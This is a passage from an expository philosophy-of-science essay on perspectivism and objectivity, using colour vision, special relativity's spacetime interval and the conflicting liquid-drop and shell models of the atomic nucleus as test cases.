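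Giere also argues that no model fits the world exactly unless it is complete, because what it omits affects what it includes. The simple pendulum rule, for example, leaves out air resistance. He therefore prefers to call a model similar to the world in certain respects rather than true. The strongest scientific claims take what he calls "a qualified, conditional form": according to this well-tested theory or reliable instrument, the world is roughly like this. Scientists are not entitled to assert the second part without the first.

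The conditional form still allows some perspectives to be better than others. Engineers model water as a continuous fluid when they study how it flows, and chemists model it as molecules when they study how a dye spreads through it. Giere thinks the molecular perspective is better overall, because a huge number of molecules can behave like a continuous fluid, but the continuous-fluid model does not explain how the dye spreads. He does not rank kinds of eyes this way, so theories resemble colour vision less closely than his argument suggests.

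Brandon finds another difference. If colours exist only in the interaction between surfaces and eyes, the analogy implies that gamma rays from the centre of the galaxy exist only in the interaction between the galaxy and a satellite. That can't be right, because the rays would have arrived even without the satellite. If the gamma rays belong to the galaxy instead, the only remaining counterpart to colour is the picture that scientists make from them, and nobody thought the picture was in the galaxy.

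Brandon makes a similar complaint about the speed of light, which has the same value in several successful theories. Giere infers that, from the perspectives of those theories, it is a constant of nature, and adds, "That is as far as realism can go". Brandon thinks this agreement is a sign that physicists have found a fact about light that will survive, perhaps in modified form, when they replace the theories. Giere's caution is reasonable about any one theory, but he doesn't explain why such different theories use the same value, and the obvious explanation is that light travels at that speed.

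### Facts that hold from every perspective

Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, distinguishes two claims a perspectivist might make. The first is that people can know only facts that hold relative to a perspective, although other facts exist. The second is that all facts hold relative to a perspective. Chakravartty rejects both, and reports that Giere, when asked, preferred something like the first.

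His main argument concerns dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain conditions. Salt dissolves in fresh water but not in water already saturated with salt. It has a single disposition, which shows in some conditions and not in others, and this is true whoever is asking. Nobody concludes that salt is soluble from one perspective and insoluble from another. Chemists can explain the disposition by the forces between molecules.

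The argument readily applies to colour if one treats the eye as a detector. A tomato in daylight tends to produce a certain response in eyes with three cone types and a different one in eyes with two, and both facts hold for everyone. A person with two working cone types can't see the difference between the tomato and its leaves as others see it, but can measure the reflected light, look up the cones' sensitivities and calculate the difference. Brandon makes much the same point about "left" and "right", arguing that once the speaker adds "from where I am sitting", the claim is as absolutely true as any other.

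Chakravartty also denies that partial knowledge has to be perspectival. An accurate description of the front of a house leaves out the back, but it doesn't contradict an accurate description of the back. He concedes that people must investigate from some standpoint. They need a particular instrument or experiment to find out what the salt will do, but what they find out is also true for people who don't use that instrument or experiment.

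Giere would probably answer that people know about cones and reflected light only through physics and physiology, which are perspectives too. That is true, but it concerns how people learn about cones and light. Massimi makes the same distinction in her version of perspectivism, in which justification depends on a perspective and truth depends on nature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Giere differently, saying that his original account contains no "perspectival facts" for Chakravartty to attack. But without them Giere seems to have little left to deny. If he means only that scientists learn everything by some fallible method, most realists agree with him.

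It is also hard to say from what perspective anyone can assert perspectivism. If it is true from no perspective, it is an exception to itself, and if it is true only from Giere's, an objectivist may decline to adopt that perspective. Giere avoids the contradiction because, as Gensollen and Jiménez-Rolland explain, he mostly defends the weakest of three versions, which says only that scientists in fact make all their claims within some perspective. He presents this as a result of studying science scientifically, and so as a conditional claim like any other.

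This answer is consistent, but it weakens the inference from eyes to theories. Giere says that vision and instruments seem undeniably perspectival because broader theories explain why they are. Optics and physiology describe both the light and the eye, so they show what the eye misses. No broader theory does the same for the best current theories, so the evidence that they too are perspectival is mostly analogy and the record of earlier theories that failed.

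The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta accepts much of Giere's account but questions the comparison with vision. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she finds three separate ideas in it: a perspective is partial, it reflects someone's interests, and it results from an interaction with the world. Critics such as Chakravartty deal with the first two and neglect the third. Chirimuuta thinks touch is a better comparison because it obviously involves contact. People squeeze a peach to check whether it is ripe, and may bruise it. In her view, scientists also learn by handling and changing things, so one should not expect a model to mirror what was there before.

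Touch is a better analogy for chemistry than for astronomy. The encyclopedia mentions the objection that some sciences, including parts of astronomy, don't seem to handle their objects at all, and it is hard to see how a satellite could alter the centre of the galaxy by observing it. Still, Giere's treatment of colour depends on Chirimuuta's third idea, and Chakravartty can accommodate that idea because a disposition is a tendency to interact in a certain way.

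### Colours as properties of surfaces

Some philosophers think that Giere gave up too soon on the idea that colours are in objects. Hatfield describes the view of David Hilbert and others that a surface's colour is its reflectance, the percentage of light it reflects at each wavelength. On this view, people agree about the colour of tomatoes because they detect the same property with similar equipment, much as people with similar thermometers agree about the temperature of a bath. It also implies that surfaces with different reflectances have different colours even when humans can't tell them apart, so there are many more colours than anyone sees.

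Identifying each colour with a surface reflectance explains why people agree about colours without making colour consist in that agreement, but the view has problems. Two whites that a painter has matched perfectly can have different reflectances, and so would count as different colours. C. L. Hardin, who holds that colours are a useful illusion, objects that reflectances do not explain why orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow while red does not look like a mixture of anything. The explanation seems to lie in how the visual system combines signals from the cones. A defender of surface colours can identify red with a large class of reflectances instead of a single one. But the members of that class may have little in common apart from their effect on human eyes, which was Giere's reason for rejecting the view.

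Other versions differ over how much the surroundings contribute. Mizrahi (2022) argues that colours are intrinsic to surfaces but depend on the illumination, so a surface can change colour when the lighting changes. Allen defends mind-independent colours by denying that different species disagree. An object can be both square and heavy, though not both square and round, because shape and weight are different kinds of property. Similarly, humans and pigeons may each perceive a different kind of colour in the same object. A pigeon can fail to see a leaf as green without seeing it as not green.

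Hatfield defines colour by its effect on perceivers, as Giere does, but asks what colour vision is for. Animals use it to spot fruit among leaves, pick out small things in dappled light and recognise objects they have seen before. None of these tasks requires an exact reading of reflectance, so Hatfield assigns objects to broad classes, such as green or red, according to how they look to normal members of a species in ordinary daylight. He considers this objective even though it is relative to the species. His broad classes provide the margin, and daylight the range, that the agreement claim requires.

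These views would differ if a disease destroyed everybody's long-wavelength cones and people came to agree that ripe and unripe tomatoes were much the same colour. Hilbert would say that everyone was now overlooking a difference between the tomatoes. Chakravartty could say that ripe tomatoes were still disposed to look red to anyone who had those cones. On Giere's account, the new judgements would be as objective as the old ones, because people would agree about them just as reliably. He could add that people's eyes now gave them less information. But to work out how much less, he would have to compare what their eyes detected with the light that the tomatoes reflect, which the disease would not have changed.

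## Length and time in relativity: what is the same for every observer

According to Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905), observers who move relative to one another get different values for lengths and durations, and none of them is mistaken. The founders of modern science had left colour out of their account of the world but kept length and duration. On their view, a tomato might look different to a bee, but its width and the number of days it took to ripen were the same for everybody. The mathematician Hermann Weyl, quoted in the web journal Log24 (2002), remarks that these scientists discarded the sense qualities as subjective and "clung to the objectivity of space, time, matter".

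### Two events and three observers

Suppose a spaceship passes Earth at 0.6 of the speed of light, and a mirror travels alongside it, two light-years to one side. As the ship passes Earth, a passenger flashes a lamp at the mirror and waits for the light to return. For the passenger, the light travels two light-years each way, so the two events, the departure of the flash and its return, are four years apart. They are no distance apart, because the passenger has been sitting beside the lamp the whole time.

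For people on Earth the ship and the mirror are moving, so the light takes a slanting path. On the way out it travels two light-years sideways and 1.5 forwards, so by Pythagoras's theorem it covers 2.5 light-years, and the way back is the same length. Light has the same speed for every observer, which was one of Einstein's starting points, so it takes five years to travel the whole five light-years. The ship travels three light-years in that time, so for people on Earth the events are five years and three light-years apart.

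If each party squares the time and subtracts the square of the distance, Earth gets 25 − 9 = 16 and the passenger gets 16 − 0 = 16. This is no accident. With t in years, x in light-years and v as a fraction of the speed of light, an observer moving at speed v gets

> t′ = (t − vx)/√(1 − v²) and x′ = (x − vt)/√(1 − v²).

Physicists call this change of description a Lorentz transformation. For t = 5 years, x = 3 light-years and a speed of 0.6 of light speed, it gives 4 years and 0 light-years. If we square the new time and subtract the square of the new distance, the terms containing both t and x cancel, leaving t² − x² whatever the speed. Here that is 16. A third observer, who passes Earth at 0.6 of light speed in the opposite direction, gets 8.5 years and 7.5 light-years, and 72.25 − 56.25 is also 16. The square root, 4 years, is the spacetime interval between the events and the time that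 passes on a clock that moves at constant velocity from one event to the other, as the passenger's watch does.

Before 1905, people who compared clocks agreed that the time between two events was the same for everyone. Their evidence was excellent at the speeds they could observe. At 30 metres a second, a driver's watch falls behind a pedestrian's by about one second in six million years. But these observers all moved slowly compared with light, much as human observers of colour all have similar cones, so they all missed the same differences. On the constitutive reading, their mistaken belief was an objective fact, as the pendulum's fixed period was for people with poor clocks.

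### The view from nowhere and the absolute conception

In Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, objectivity is first of all a method of understanding. People step back from their view of something and form a new conception, which includes the old view and its relation to the world. Nagel describes how physics did this in three steps:

1. People realise that things cause their perceptions by acting on their bodies, which are themselves part of the physical world.
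2. They realise that the same physical properties also affect other things, and can exist when nobody perceives them. The true nature of these properties therefore need not resemble the way they appear.
3. They try to form a conception of that nature that does not depend on how things look, feel or sound to humans or to any other perceivers.

Similar steps apply to the flashes. The readings of four and five years arise because differently moving clocks encounter the same events. The light would make its trip even without clocks, so a physicist can look for a description that doesn't refer to any observer's motion. The interval is part of such a description. Nagel expects people to repeat the process, so that a conception that once seemed fully objective comes to look like another appearance, as duration did. He adds that creatures with quite different senses could share the result if they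 were rational and could do mathematics.

Nagel credits Bernard Williams with an excellent account of the same idea. In *Descartes: The Project of Pure Enquiry* (1978), Williams begins with two people who both have knowledge of the world but represent it differently. If both representations are of one world, there must be some account that relates them, includes the two people, and explains why each represents things as they do. This account may also be partial, in which case a wider one must explain it and its rivals. Williams concludes that the idea of knowledge commits people to a conception at the end of the series, which he calls the absolute conception. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, it has to explain both "the various perspectival views of the world" and how it is itself possible.

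The absolute conception is supposed to explain why correct readings differ and to predict readings that nobody has taken. Agreement alone cannot do this. Observers on Earth and the passenger could agree to use Earth's figures, just as people can settle any dispute by siding with whoever has the higher rank, an example from the same encyclopedia. But their agreement wouldn't explain why the passenger's watch shows four years, or predict the third observer's reading of 8.5. According to the encyclopedia, people can often explain and predict such things without the absolute conception, since a theory can predict well without describing the world as it really is. The pendulum rule is an example.

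Halvorson (2023), in *Invariance and ontology in relativistic physics*, doubts that two correct descriptions need a third one underlying them. A German–English dictionary turns correct German descriptions into correct English ones, and nobody demands a language-neutral theory of the world to justify it. Halvorson asks why the Lorentz transformation, which converts the passenger's figures into Earth's, should need a similar justification. The comparison is imperfect because lexicographers compile a dictionary word by word from what speakers say, whereas a physicist can calculate the readings of observers at every speed, including observers nobody has met, from one short formula. This seems to call for more explanation than a dictionary does.

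Halvorson also questions whether the interval provides the explanation. If someone on Earth asks why the flash came back when the ship was three light-years away, the ship's speed and the mirror's position would answer the question, but "because the interval is 4" hardly would. Halvorson suggests that an object's own properties are those it has in the frame where it is at rest, and that these explain what other observers measure. If so, the explanation starts from one observer's frame but still accounts for both sets of readings, which is much of what Williams wanted.

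### Objectivity as invariance

Some physicists and philosophers have drawn a simpler lesson from relativity, that to be objective is to be invariant. Max Born, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, said in a lecture quoted on Quotewise that everything people perceive appears in innumerable aspects, and "The concept of the object is the invariant of all these aspects". A plate looks round from above and oval from the side, and the idea of one round plate accounts for all the ovals. Born thought the invariant properties of electrons justified continuing to call them particles, although they do not have positions and motions in the usual way.

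Robert Nozick based a general theory of objectivity on invariance in *Invariances* (2001). Colin McGinn's review in The New York Review of Books reports that Nozick starts from three marks of an objective fact: people can access it in different ways, for example through different senses or in different laboratories; they can agree about it; and it holds whatever anyone believes, hopes or measures. Nozick claims that invariance "underlies and explains" all three.

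On this account, therefore, agreement follows from objectivity. The interval is 4 from every standpoint, so everyone who measures it correctly will get 4. The agreement claim instead infers objectivity from agreement, and the old consensus about duration shows that this inference is less safe.

McGinn objects that a quantity can be relative without being subjective. The events are five years apart for Earth regardless of anyone's mind, and the passenger can calculate the figure and accept it. This is an objective fact by Nozick's own three marks. Bas van Fraassen makes a similar point in another passage on Log24. He notes that "objective" has many opposites, including "subjective", "relative" and "unreal", and he denies that length, though relative, is subjective or unreal. So relativity showed that a statement about length is incomplete without a frame of reference, as a statement about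 left and right is incomplete without the speaker's position. It did not move length into the mind, as earlier scientists had done with colour.

McGinn also complains that every fact is invariant under some changes and not under others. Nozick says that a bottle keeps its shape when turned or carried across the room. But if someone dents the bottle where it stands, its shape changes and its position doesn't, and nobody concludes that only the position is objective. Someone's thoughts can also stay the same while they walk about. Nozick could reply that denting a bottle changes the bottle, whereas a change of standpoint changes only the description. That seems right, but it leaves open which changes are merely changes of standpoint.

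### Who decides which standpoints count

In *Objectivity, invariance, and convention* (2007), Debs and Redhead distinguish three notions of objectivity: agreement among some observers, existence over and above any observer's experience, and agreement about something that exists in that way. They then define a fourth, perspectival objectivity, which applies to features of a physicist's idealised model. The model consists of elements and the relations among them. An automorphism rearranges the elements but keeps all those relations, as turning a square through 90 degrees keeps the distances between its corners. A feature is perspectivally objective if it is the same under every automorphism, provided that one can interpret the automorphisms as changes of perspective and extend them to other cases.

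The outcome depends on what the physicist puts into the model. Sebastian Lutz and Stephan Hartmann, in their part of Nounou, Dorato and colleagues (2010), *A new perspective on objectivity and conventionalism*, point out that one can make any feature invariant by including it among the model's relations. The two events in the example give different invariants under different rules:

| Changes of standpoint that count | What stays the same |
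| --- | --- |
| Changes of position and direction, for observers at rest relative to Earth | 5 years and 3 light-years |
| The same, plus steady motion by the rules physicists used before Einstein | 5 years, but not the distance |
| The same, plus steady motion by Lorentz transformations | The interval of 4 years, but neither the time nor the distance |
| All of these, plus changes of unit | Only the ratio of one interval to another, since 4 years is also 48 months |

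Debs and Redhead accept that physicists make such choices partly by convention. Physicists usually judge a choice by whether it extends to other cases and whether it leads to new discoveries, but both criteria can mislead. Debs and Redhead still think that physics may represent reality objectively. Lutz and Hartmann reply that the definition makes a feature objective only relative to a chosen model, so it does not establish that anything exists apart from observers. Establishing that would require the world itself to single out one model.

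Facts about the world settle much of the choice in the example. Under the older rules, the passenger's watch should show five years. Experiments rule this out, because fast-moving unstable particles last longer than the same particles at rest, by the factor in Lorentz's formula. Nothing rules out the first row in the same way, since Earth's figures are correct for Earth. Physicists consider a wider range of standpoints because they have found no law of nature that singles out Earth's state of motion. The choice between years and months is a convention. The question "who decides?" therefore has a different answer for each row, and physicists can usually tell which answer applies.

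Dasgupta objects that we can call something a mere change of standpoint only if we have already drawn a line between the observer and the world. Putting everything mental on the observer's side isn't enough, as left and right show, and he doubts that any general rule would help. Unless the world itself contains the line, he argues, "independent of the observer" means independent of whatever people happen to count as the observer. This matters little in relativity, because a physicist gets the same figures whether the ship's speed is treated as part of the passenger's standpoint or as another fact about the world.

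Invariance may also be too strict a requirement. If each electron had an individual identity beyond its charge, mass and other properties, swapping two electrons would make a real difference that would not appear in any physical description. Van Fraassen says this identity would not be invariant, but would not be subjective or unreal either. Debs and Redhead limit their definition to relations partly for this reason. Lutz and Hartmann are less worried because they doubt that a thing could change its identity while all its properties stayed the same.

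### Objections to the view from nowhere

Nagel argues that an objective conception cannot include everything real. Physicists make progress by setting appearances aside, so their account leaves them out, although appearances exist too. An account of the interval covers what the passenger's watch shows but not what it is like to wait four years for a flash. For minds, Nagel proposes a different kind of objectivity, in which people think of their own point of view as one among many, much as they can think of space as having no centre. He expects even this conception to be incomplete, because nobody can fully grasp the experiences of very different creatures. He accepts this because he sees no reason why the world must be objectively comprehensible.

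Axtell (2016) points out in *Objectivity and 'First Philosophies'* that Nagel, contrary to a common assumption, does not think people can reach the view from nowhere. Nagel believes they can become more detached by degrees, but he is also radically sceptical, because they never learn how much they are still missing. People end up either alternating between an inner and an outer view of themselves or having what he calls "double vision".

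Crary (2019), in *Objectivity*, argues that Nagel and Williams rely on a metaphor when they treat the human senses and feelings as perspectives and tell people to abstract from them. Someone who looks at a plate from the side has a literal perspective, and can correct for it by recognised laws that relate one line of sight to another. Crary says there are no such laws for the senses and feelings, and that the comparison gives very weak support to the demand to abstract from them. Crary would allow some qualities that depend on human responses, possibly including colours, to count as fully objective.

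If Crary is right, relativity is a misleadingly good example. An observer's motion is close to a literal perspective, and the Lorentz transformation is the kind of law Crary has in mind. But no formula converts what one person finds funny into what another finds funny. Colour is in between, since physiologists can calculate which lights will look the same to another kind of eye.

Crary also questions whether mathematics is as free of human standpoints as Nagel assumes. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to count in twos, reaches 1,000 and continues with 1,004 and 1,008. No finite list of earlier answers can rule this out. To tell that a pupil has understood, teachers must rely partly on the pupil's own sense of how to go on. Crary concedes that this is unlikely to sway Nagel or Williams. They already accept that people's concepts are human, and Nagel calls complete detachment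 "an unreachable ideal", but they think scientific methods can bring people closer to it.

Hilary Putnam, in *Objectivity and the Science/Ethics Distinction*, rejects Williams's ideal of an absolute conception, which would contain only concepts on which all determined investigators would converge. Putnam sees no evidence that science is heading for a single picture of the world. Some equations last, and Newton's theory still describes gravitational fields approximately under certain conditions. But Einstein's theory of gravity completely changed the picture behind Newton's equations, and another theory may do the same to Einstein's. Physicists can also treat points in space either as individual things or as mere limits. A defender of Williams can fairly reply that none of this affects the result for the two events, which is 4 however one thinks of points, but must then give up the idea that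 science will settle what the world consists of.

Putnam's other main argument concerns the relation between words and things. Williams thinks investigators would converge on certain statements because "that is how things are". According to Putnam, this explains something only if words really are related to the things they stand for. Physics does not include such a relation, and Williams himself suggests that meaning is a matter of perspective. The idea of describing the world as it is would then depend on something the absolute conception leaves out. This is a serious problem for Williams, who requires the conception to explain how it is possible. It doesn't affect the more modest claim that one theory explains both the passenger's readings and Earth's. Putnam would be content with that sort of claim. He thinks people can answer questions that arise at a particular time and place and can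 judge some views to be better than others, which he calls "objectivity enough".

Arthur Fine offers another alternative in *The Viewpoint of No-One in Particular* (1998). He treats objectivity as a feature of how people carry out an inquiry, meant to give others a reason to trust the outcome. In a blind trial, for example, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the drug, so their hopes have less influence on the result. Fine warns that reaching a result impartially does not show that it describes the world from no viewpoint. The flashes support his warning. Anyone on Earth who times them carefully will get five years, and others can trust that figure, but it holds only for observers who share Earth's motion. An equally careful passenger gets four years, and impartial procedure does not explain the difference.

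*Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective* (Daston, 1992) traces the ideal of escaping from perspective to eighteenth-century writing on art and morals. David Hume advised critics to forget their friendships and enmities and to judge a work "as a man in general". Adam Smith asked people to weigh their own interests against a stranger's as an impartial third person would. Natural scientists adopted the ideal only in the mid-nineteenth century, when they began to work in large laboratories and international commissions and had to communicate with colleagues of different nationality, training and skill.

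Daston distinguishes this ideal from the attempt to find the ultimate structure of reality. The ideal mainly requires that people can communicate their results, and they may sacrifice deeper or more accurate knowledge to do so. For example, a laboratory that accepts only what everybody can see will have no use for one person's ability to see an unusually faint glow. Freedom from perspective was therefore partly a way to get strangers to agree. This weakens the assumption that whatever is free of personal differences must also be closest to reality, though it doesn't show that the ideal is mistaken, since people can adopt a good standard for practical reasons.

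Daston says that Hume wanted critics to be able to take up many points of view, whereas Nagel's detached observer does without one. A physicist does something similar to Hume's critic when using the Lorentz transformation to work out what each observer will measure. By comparing these measurements, the physicist also learns which quantities are invariant and can be described without taking any observer's viewpoint.

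### Whether doubts about objectivity presuppose it

Nagel answers the critics of objectivity in *The Last Word* (1997). Anyone who argues that logic merely reflects human nature or a particular culture has to use logic to do so. Nagel concludes that nobody can question the objectivity of such basic ways of thinking without eventually relying on it. He answers the claim that all beliefs are subjective with a dilemma that perspectivism also faces. The claim refutes itself if it is meant to be objective, and if it is subjective too, it gives nobody a reason to accept it.

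A. W. Moore, in *One or Two Dogmas of Objectivism*, sympathises with Nagel's aim but thinks Nagel makes the task too easy for himself. The doubter has to assume that the rules of logic are correct, but it does not follow that they are correct from no point of view. Moore compares this to the belief that today is Friday, which can be true even though its truth depends on the day someone holds it. Moore replies to the dilemma that people can have subjective reasons for a subjective claim, and that the claim still conflicts with its denial from the same point of view.

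Moore also wishes Nagel had tried his argument on beliefs that are not objective, such as beliefs about humour or colour. Without examples where the argument fails, readers can't tell whether it would defend almost any belief people find hard to give up. Moore accepts that objective beliefs are possible, but thinks it takes hard work to show that a particular belief contains no hidden reference to "me" or "us".

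Relativity supplies an example of such a hidden reference, because whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on the observer's motion. Before Einstein, people naturally assumed that the answer was the same for everyone, and did not notice that their idea of a single present for the whole universe depended on their own motion. When the flash returns to the ship, clocks on Earth show that five years have passed by Earth's reckoning, but only 3.2 years by the passenger's. Einstein discovered this dependence by asking how people in relative motion could use light signals to check whether distant clocks agreed.

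## The atomic nucleus: conflicting models that each work within limits

The passenger and the people on Earth describe the same two events differently, but the Lorentz transformation converts either description into the other. Nuclear physicists have long used two descriptions of the atomic nucleus that at first had no such link. In the liquid-drop model, protons and neutrons (together called nucleons) stick to their neighbours like molecules in a drop of water. In the shell model, each nucleon moves almost freely through the whole nucleus. Both models make good predictions within known limits.

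### The liquid-drop model

George Gamow proposed the liquid-drop model, and in 1935 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker based a formula on it for binding energy, the energy it takes to pull a nucleus apart into separate nucleons. For a nucleus with Z protons and A nucleons in all, the binding energy in millions of electronvolts (MeV) is roughly

> B = 15.8A − 18.3A^(2/3) − 0.714Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − 23.2(A − 2Z)²/A + δ.

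Iron-56 has 26 protons and 30 neutrons, so the terms come to:

| Term | Reason for it | Iron-56 (MeV) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume, 15.8A | Each nucleon attracts only those close to it, so twice as many nucleons have about twice as many bonds | +884.8 |
| Surface, 18.3A^(2/3) | Nucleons at the surface have fewer neighbours | −267.9 |
| Electrical, 0.714Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) | Every proton repels every other proton | −121.3 |
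| Asymmetry, 23.2(A − 2Z)²/A | If neutrons outnumber protons, the extra neutrons must occupy states of higher energy | −6.6 |
| Pairing, δ | Like nucleons bind in pairs, which adds 12/√A if both numbers are even, subtracts it if both are odd, and otherwise makes no difference | +1.6 |

The total is 490.6 MeV, or 8.76 MeV per nucleon, and the measured value is 8.79. Physicists choose the five coefficients to fit measured masses, so this agreement is not an independent test. But they must use the same five values for all of the two thousand or more nuclei whose masses they have measured.

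The model also explains fission. If uranium-236 splits into two equal halves, the halves have more total surface than the original nucleus, and creating that extra surface takes about 182 MeV. Moving the protons in one half away from those in the other releases about 365 MeV. The formula therefore predicts a net release of about 180 MeV, close to the roughly 200 MeV that the fission of a uranium nucleus actually releases. Möller (2023) recounts that physicists could interpret fission once they had extended the formula to nuclei that are not round.

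The formula does badly for very light nuclei. It gives helium-4 a binding energy of 22 MeV, but the true figure is 28 MeV. According to FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Shell model*, a classical drop also cannot account for a nucleus's spin, its magnetism or the gamma rays it emits. LibreTexts' *Nuclear Models* points out that the formula describes masses well on average but fails at certain numbers of protons or neutrons. For example, removing a neutron from lead-208, which has 126 neutrons, takes 7.4 MeV, but removing one from lead-209, which has 127, takes only 3.9 MeV. The formula gives 7.2 and 5.3 MeV, so it misses almost half of the decrease.

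### The shell model

Nuclei are unusually stable if they have 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons. Physicists call these the magic numbers, and explain them much as they explain why helium and neon hardly react. In the shell model, each nucleon (a proton or neutron) moves in the average pull of all the others. Quantum mechanics allows it only certain energies, and the exclusion principle says that no two protons, and no two neutrons, can occupy the same state. Nucleons therefore fill the states from the lowest energy up. When a group of states is full and the next state has much higher energy, the next nucleon has to go there and is easy to remove, like the last neutron in lead-209.

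The simplest version gives the wrong numbers above 20. If the pull grows in proportion to the distance from the centre, like a spring's, the groups are full at 2, 8, 20, 40, 70 and 112. In 1949 Maria Goeppert Mayer and a group that included Hans Jensen independently corrected this by adding an effect of spin. A nucleon has less energy when its spin points the same way as its orbital motion, and this effect is strongest for the nucleons that orbit fastest. It moves 8 states down into the gap above 20, which makes 28. Higher up, it moves 10 states down to join the first 40, 12 to join the first 70 and 14 to join the first 112, which makes 50, 82 and 126.

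The model also predicts the spins of many nuclei. Oxygen-17 has 8 protons and 9 neutrons, and all but one neutron are in full groups. Full groups have no net spin, so the nucleus should have the spin of the remaining neutron, 5/2 in the usual units, which matches the measured value.

The simple shell model works less well for nuclei far from the magic numbers. Many of these nuclei are shaped like a rugby ball and rotate as a whole, which cannot be explained by the motion of a single nucleon in a round nucleus. The model also predicts total binding energies poorly and is a bad starting point for describing fission, in which all the nucleons move together. Physicists can improve it by letting the outer nucleons interact, but the number of possible arrangements soon becomes too large for any computer to handle.

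### What users of the two models agree on

Both models pass the agreement claim's test. Physicists in many laboratories have found that the drop formula gives the binding energies of medium and heavy nuclei to within a percent or two, and that the shell model gives the right spins near the magic numbers. Yet the models cannot both be right about how a nucleon moves, because in the drop model it travels hardly any distance before hitting another, like a molecule in a drop of water, while in the shell model it crosses the nucleus without hitting anything.

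Physicists have long been open about using conflicting models of the nucleus. In *The Atomic Nucleus*, Peierls (1959) told general readers that different approaches to the nucleus suggest different pictures of it. In *Nuclear models*, a Physics Today article, Inglis (1969) wrote that physicists use several models because the properties of the nucleus are elusive and some seem "almost self-contradictory". The models did not divide these physicists into two camps, since the same person could use the liquid-drop model for fission and the shell model for spin. The case therefore differs from that of the dress, where some viewers were wrong about the color of the cloth.

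Strictly, the agreement claim covers only predictions, so by that standard the drop formula is objective for binding energies whether or not nucleons behave like water molecules. The two models' predictions conflict only if the margin of error is small. For the energy needed to remove the last neutron from lead-209, they differ by about 1.4 MeV. That is less than 0.1% of the nucleus's total binding energy, which the drop formula is meant to predict, but more than a third of the energy needed to remove the neutron.

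Most people who call a model objective mean more than this. If agreement is evidence that a model is true, then physicists' agreement gives equally good reasons to believe two conflicting descriptions of the nucleus. Philosophers call this the problem of inconsistent models. In *Perspectival modeling*, Massimi (2018) presents it as a dilemma. If only one of the models describes the nucleus accurately, it is unclear why physicists need the others. If several do, the nucleus seems to have properties that exclude one another.

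### Morrison's argument against realism

The philosopher Margaret Morrison argued in 2011 that the nuclear models do not support realism, the view that a theory's success suggests it is at least roughly true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she counts more than two dozen models of the nucleus, most of them incompatible with one another. Giere ties every scientific claim to a perspective, so a follower of his would say that the nucleus is a classical object from the perspective of the drop model and a quantum object from the perspective of the shell model. Morrison answers that physicists know it is a quantum object. They use the drop model because it gives useful answers, and in her view calling it a perspective adds nothing. She concludes that perspectivism is "simply a re-branded version of instrumentalism", the view that models are tools for making predictions. She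 does not accept the shell model as the true account either, since it explains only part of the evidence and has its own difficulties.

The encyclopedia replies that Morrison assumes the nucleus has definite properties apart from any model, which Giere would probably deny. But it concedes that perspectivists need to explain why this assumption seems so natural. They usually say that each model selects some of a thing's properties and leaves out others. This account works for the front and back of a house, but no model can select a property that the nucleus does not have.

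Morrison's argument is weaker than it looks, because the drop formula is not really classical. The asymmetry term comes from the exclusion principle. Without it, the formula would predict that nuclei made entirely of neutrons are the most tightly bound, because neutrons do not repel one another electrically. The volume and surface terms require only that nucleons attract at short range and keep about the same distance apart, so a heap of sticky marbles would produce them as well as a liquid would. The formula's success is therefore evidence for short-range attraction and constant density, both of which users of the shell model accept. Massimi mentions a similar realist answer, that the drop model is approximately true about how fission releases energy and false about the nuclear fluid.

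The exclusion principle also explains how nucleons that attract one another strongly can move almost freely. Two colliding nucleons would have to move into different states, but other nucleons already occupy nearly all the states within reach, so most collisions cannot happen. This removes much of the contradiction. The comparison with water is still false, but physicists can use the formula without it.

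### Chakravartty's reply and the links between models

Chakravartty explains salt by its tendencies, and this approach also seems to suit the nucleus. A nucleus tends to divide like a charged drop when stretched, and to give up its neutrons in steps as they are removed one by one. He compares such cases to asking the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. If the question is why he robbed banks and not shops, the answer is that banks are where the money is. If it is why he didn't live honestly, the answer may be an unhappy childhood. Both answers can be true, and "What is a nucleus?" can likewise have several true answers, depending on what the questioner wants to compare.

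Chakravartty is much harsher on the view that facts depend on perspectives. He says such a world would be a "tortured assembly of Frankenstein facts", in which water was both continuous and made of particles. In a later book, as summarised in Middlebury's *Inconsistent Ontologies and Incompatible Beliefs*, he argues that perspectivism about what exists is always irrelevant, incoherent or unstable. He considers it unstable because, when examined, it turns into either claims that are true for everybody or a view on which the higher-level descriptions are merely convenient. The second view is close to Morrison's instrumentalism.

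His treatment of tendencies does not quite settle the nuclear case. Salt dissolves in one glass and not in another because the water is different. But a lead-208 nucleus left undisturbed is in a single condition, and physicists use both models to calculate its mass. Here they need an account of how the models fit together. Rueger (2016) makes this point generally in *Perspectival realism and incompatible models*. He argues that relations between models explain how they fit together, and that realists were already relying on these relations, so perspectivism has no clear advantage.

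Vilen Strutinsky found such a relation in the 1960s. In the shell model, the summed energies of independent nucleons change mostly smoothly as nuclei get heavier, with bumps near the magic numbers. The model gets the bumps right but the smooth part wrong, so Strutinsky kept the bumps and replaced the smooth part with the drop model's energy. For lead-208, the formula above gives 1,628 MeV and the measured value is 1,636, so the bump has to supply about 8 MeV, or 0.5%. On this account, the drop model describes the nucleus with shell effects averaged out, and it works well because the bumps are small.

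Combining the drop model with shell effects matters most for very heavy elements. Physicists using the drop model alone once expected elements beyond number 104 to split almost as soon as they formed. Shell effects make some of them last longer, and laboratories have now produced elements up to 118. According to CERN's *ISOLDE Seminar*, a droplet model of this combined type is one of the most widely used for nuclear masses. It took more than thirty years to reduce the model's error from 0.83 to 0.56 MeV.

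### Massimi's perspectival realism

Massimi agrees with Morrison and Chakravartty that inconsistent models are a problem for Giere's version of perspectivism. She thinks the problem depends on two assumptions that a realist can drop. One is that a model gives knowledge only if its parts correspond one by one to parts of the thing it models. The other is that a model is true because the thing has the essential properties the model ascribes to it. Under these assumptions, a nucleus cannot be both essentially a drop and essentially a set of shells.

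In her alternative, some models are guides to what is possible. Scientists use them to work out what could happen if certain conditions held, and then to narrow the possibilities down. Her 2018 examples came from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where physicists use many models to find out which new particles might exist. The models contradict one another, but this is not a problem because nobody claims that all the particles exist. Ruling out a particle is progress even if every model turns out to be wrong.

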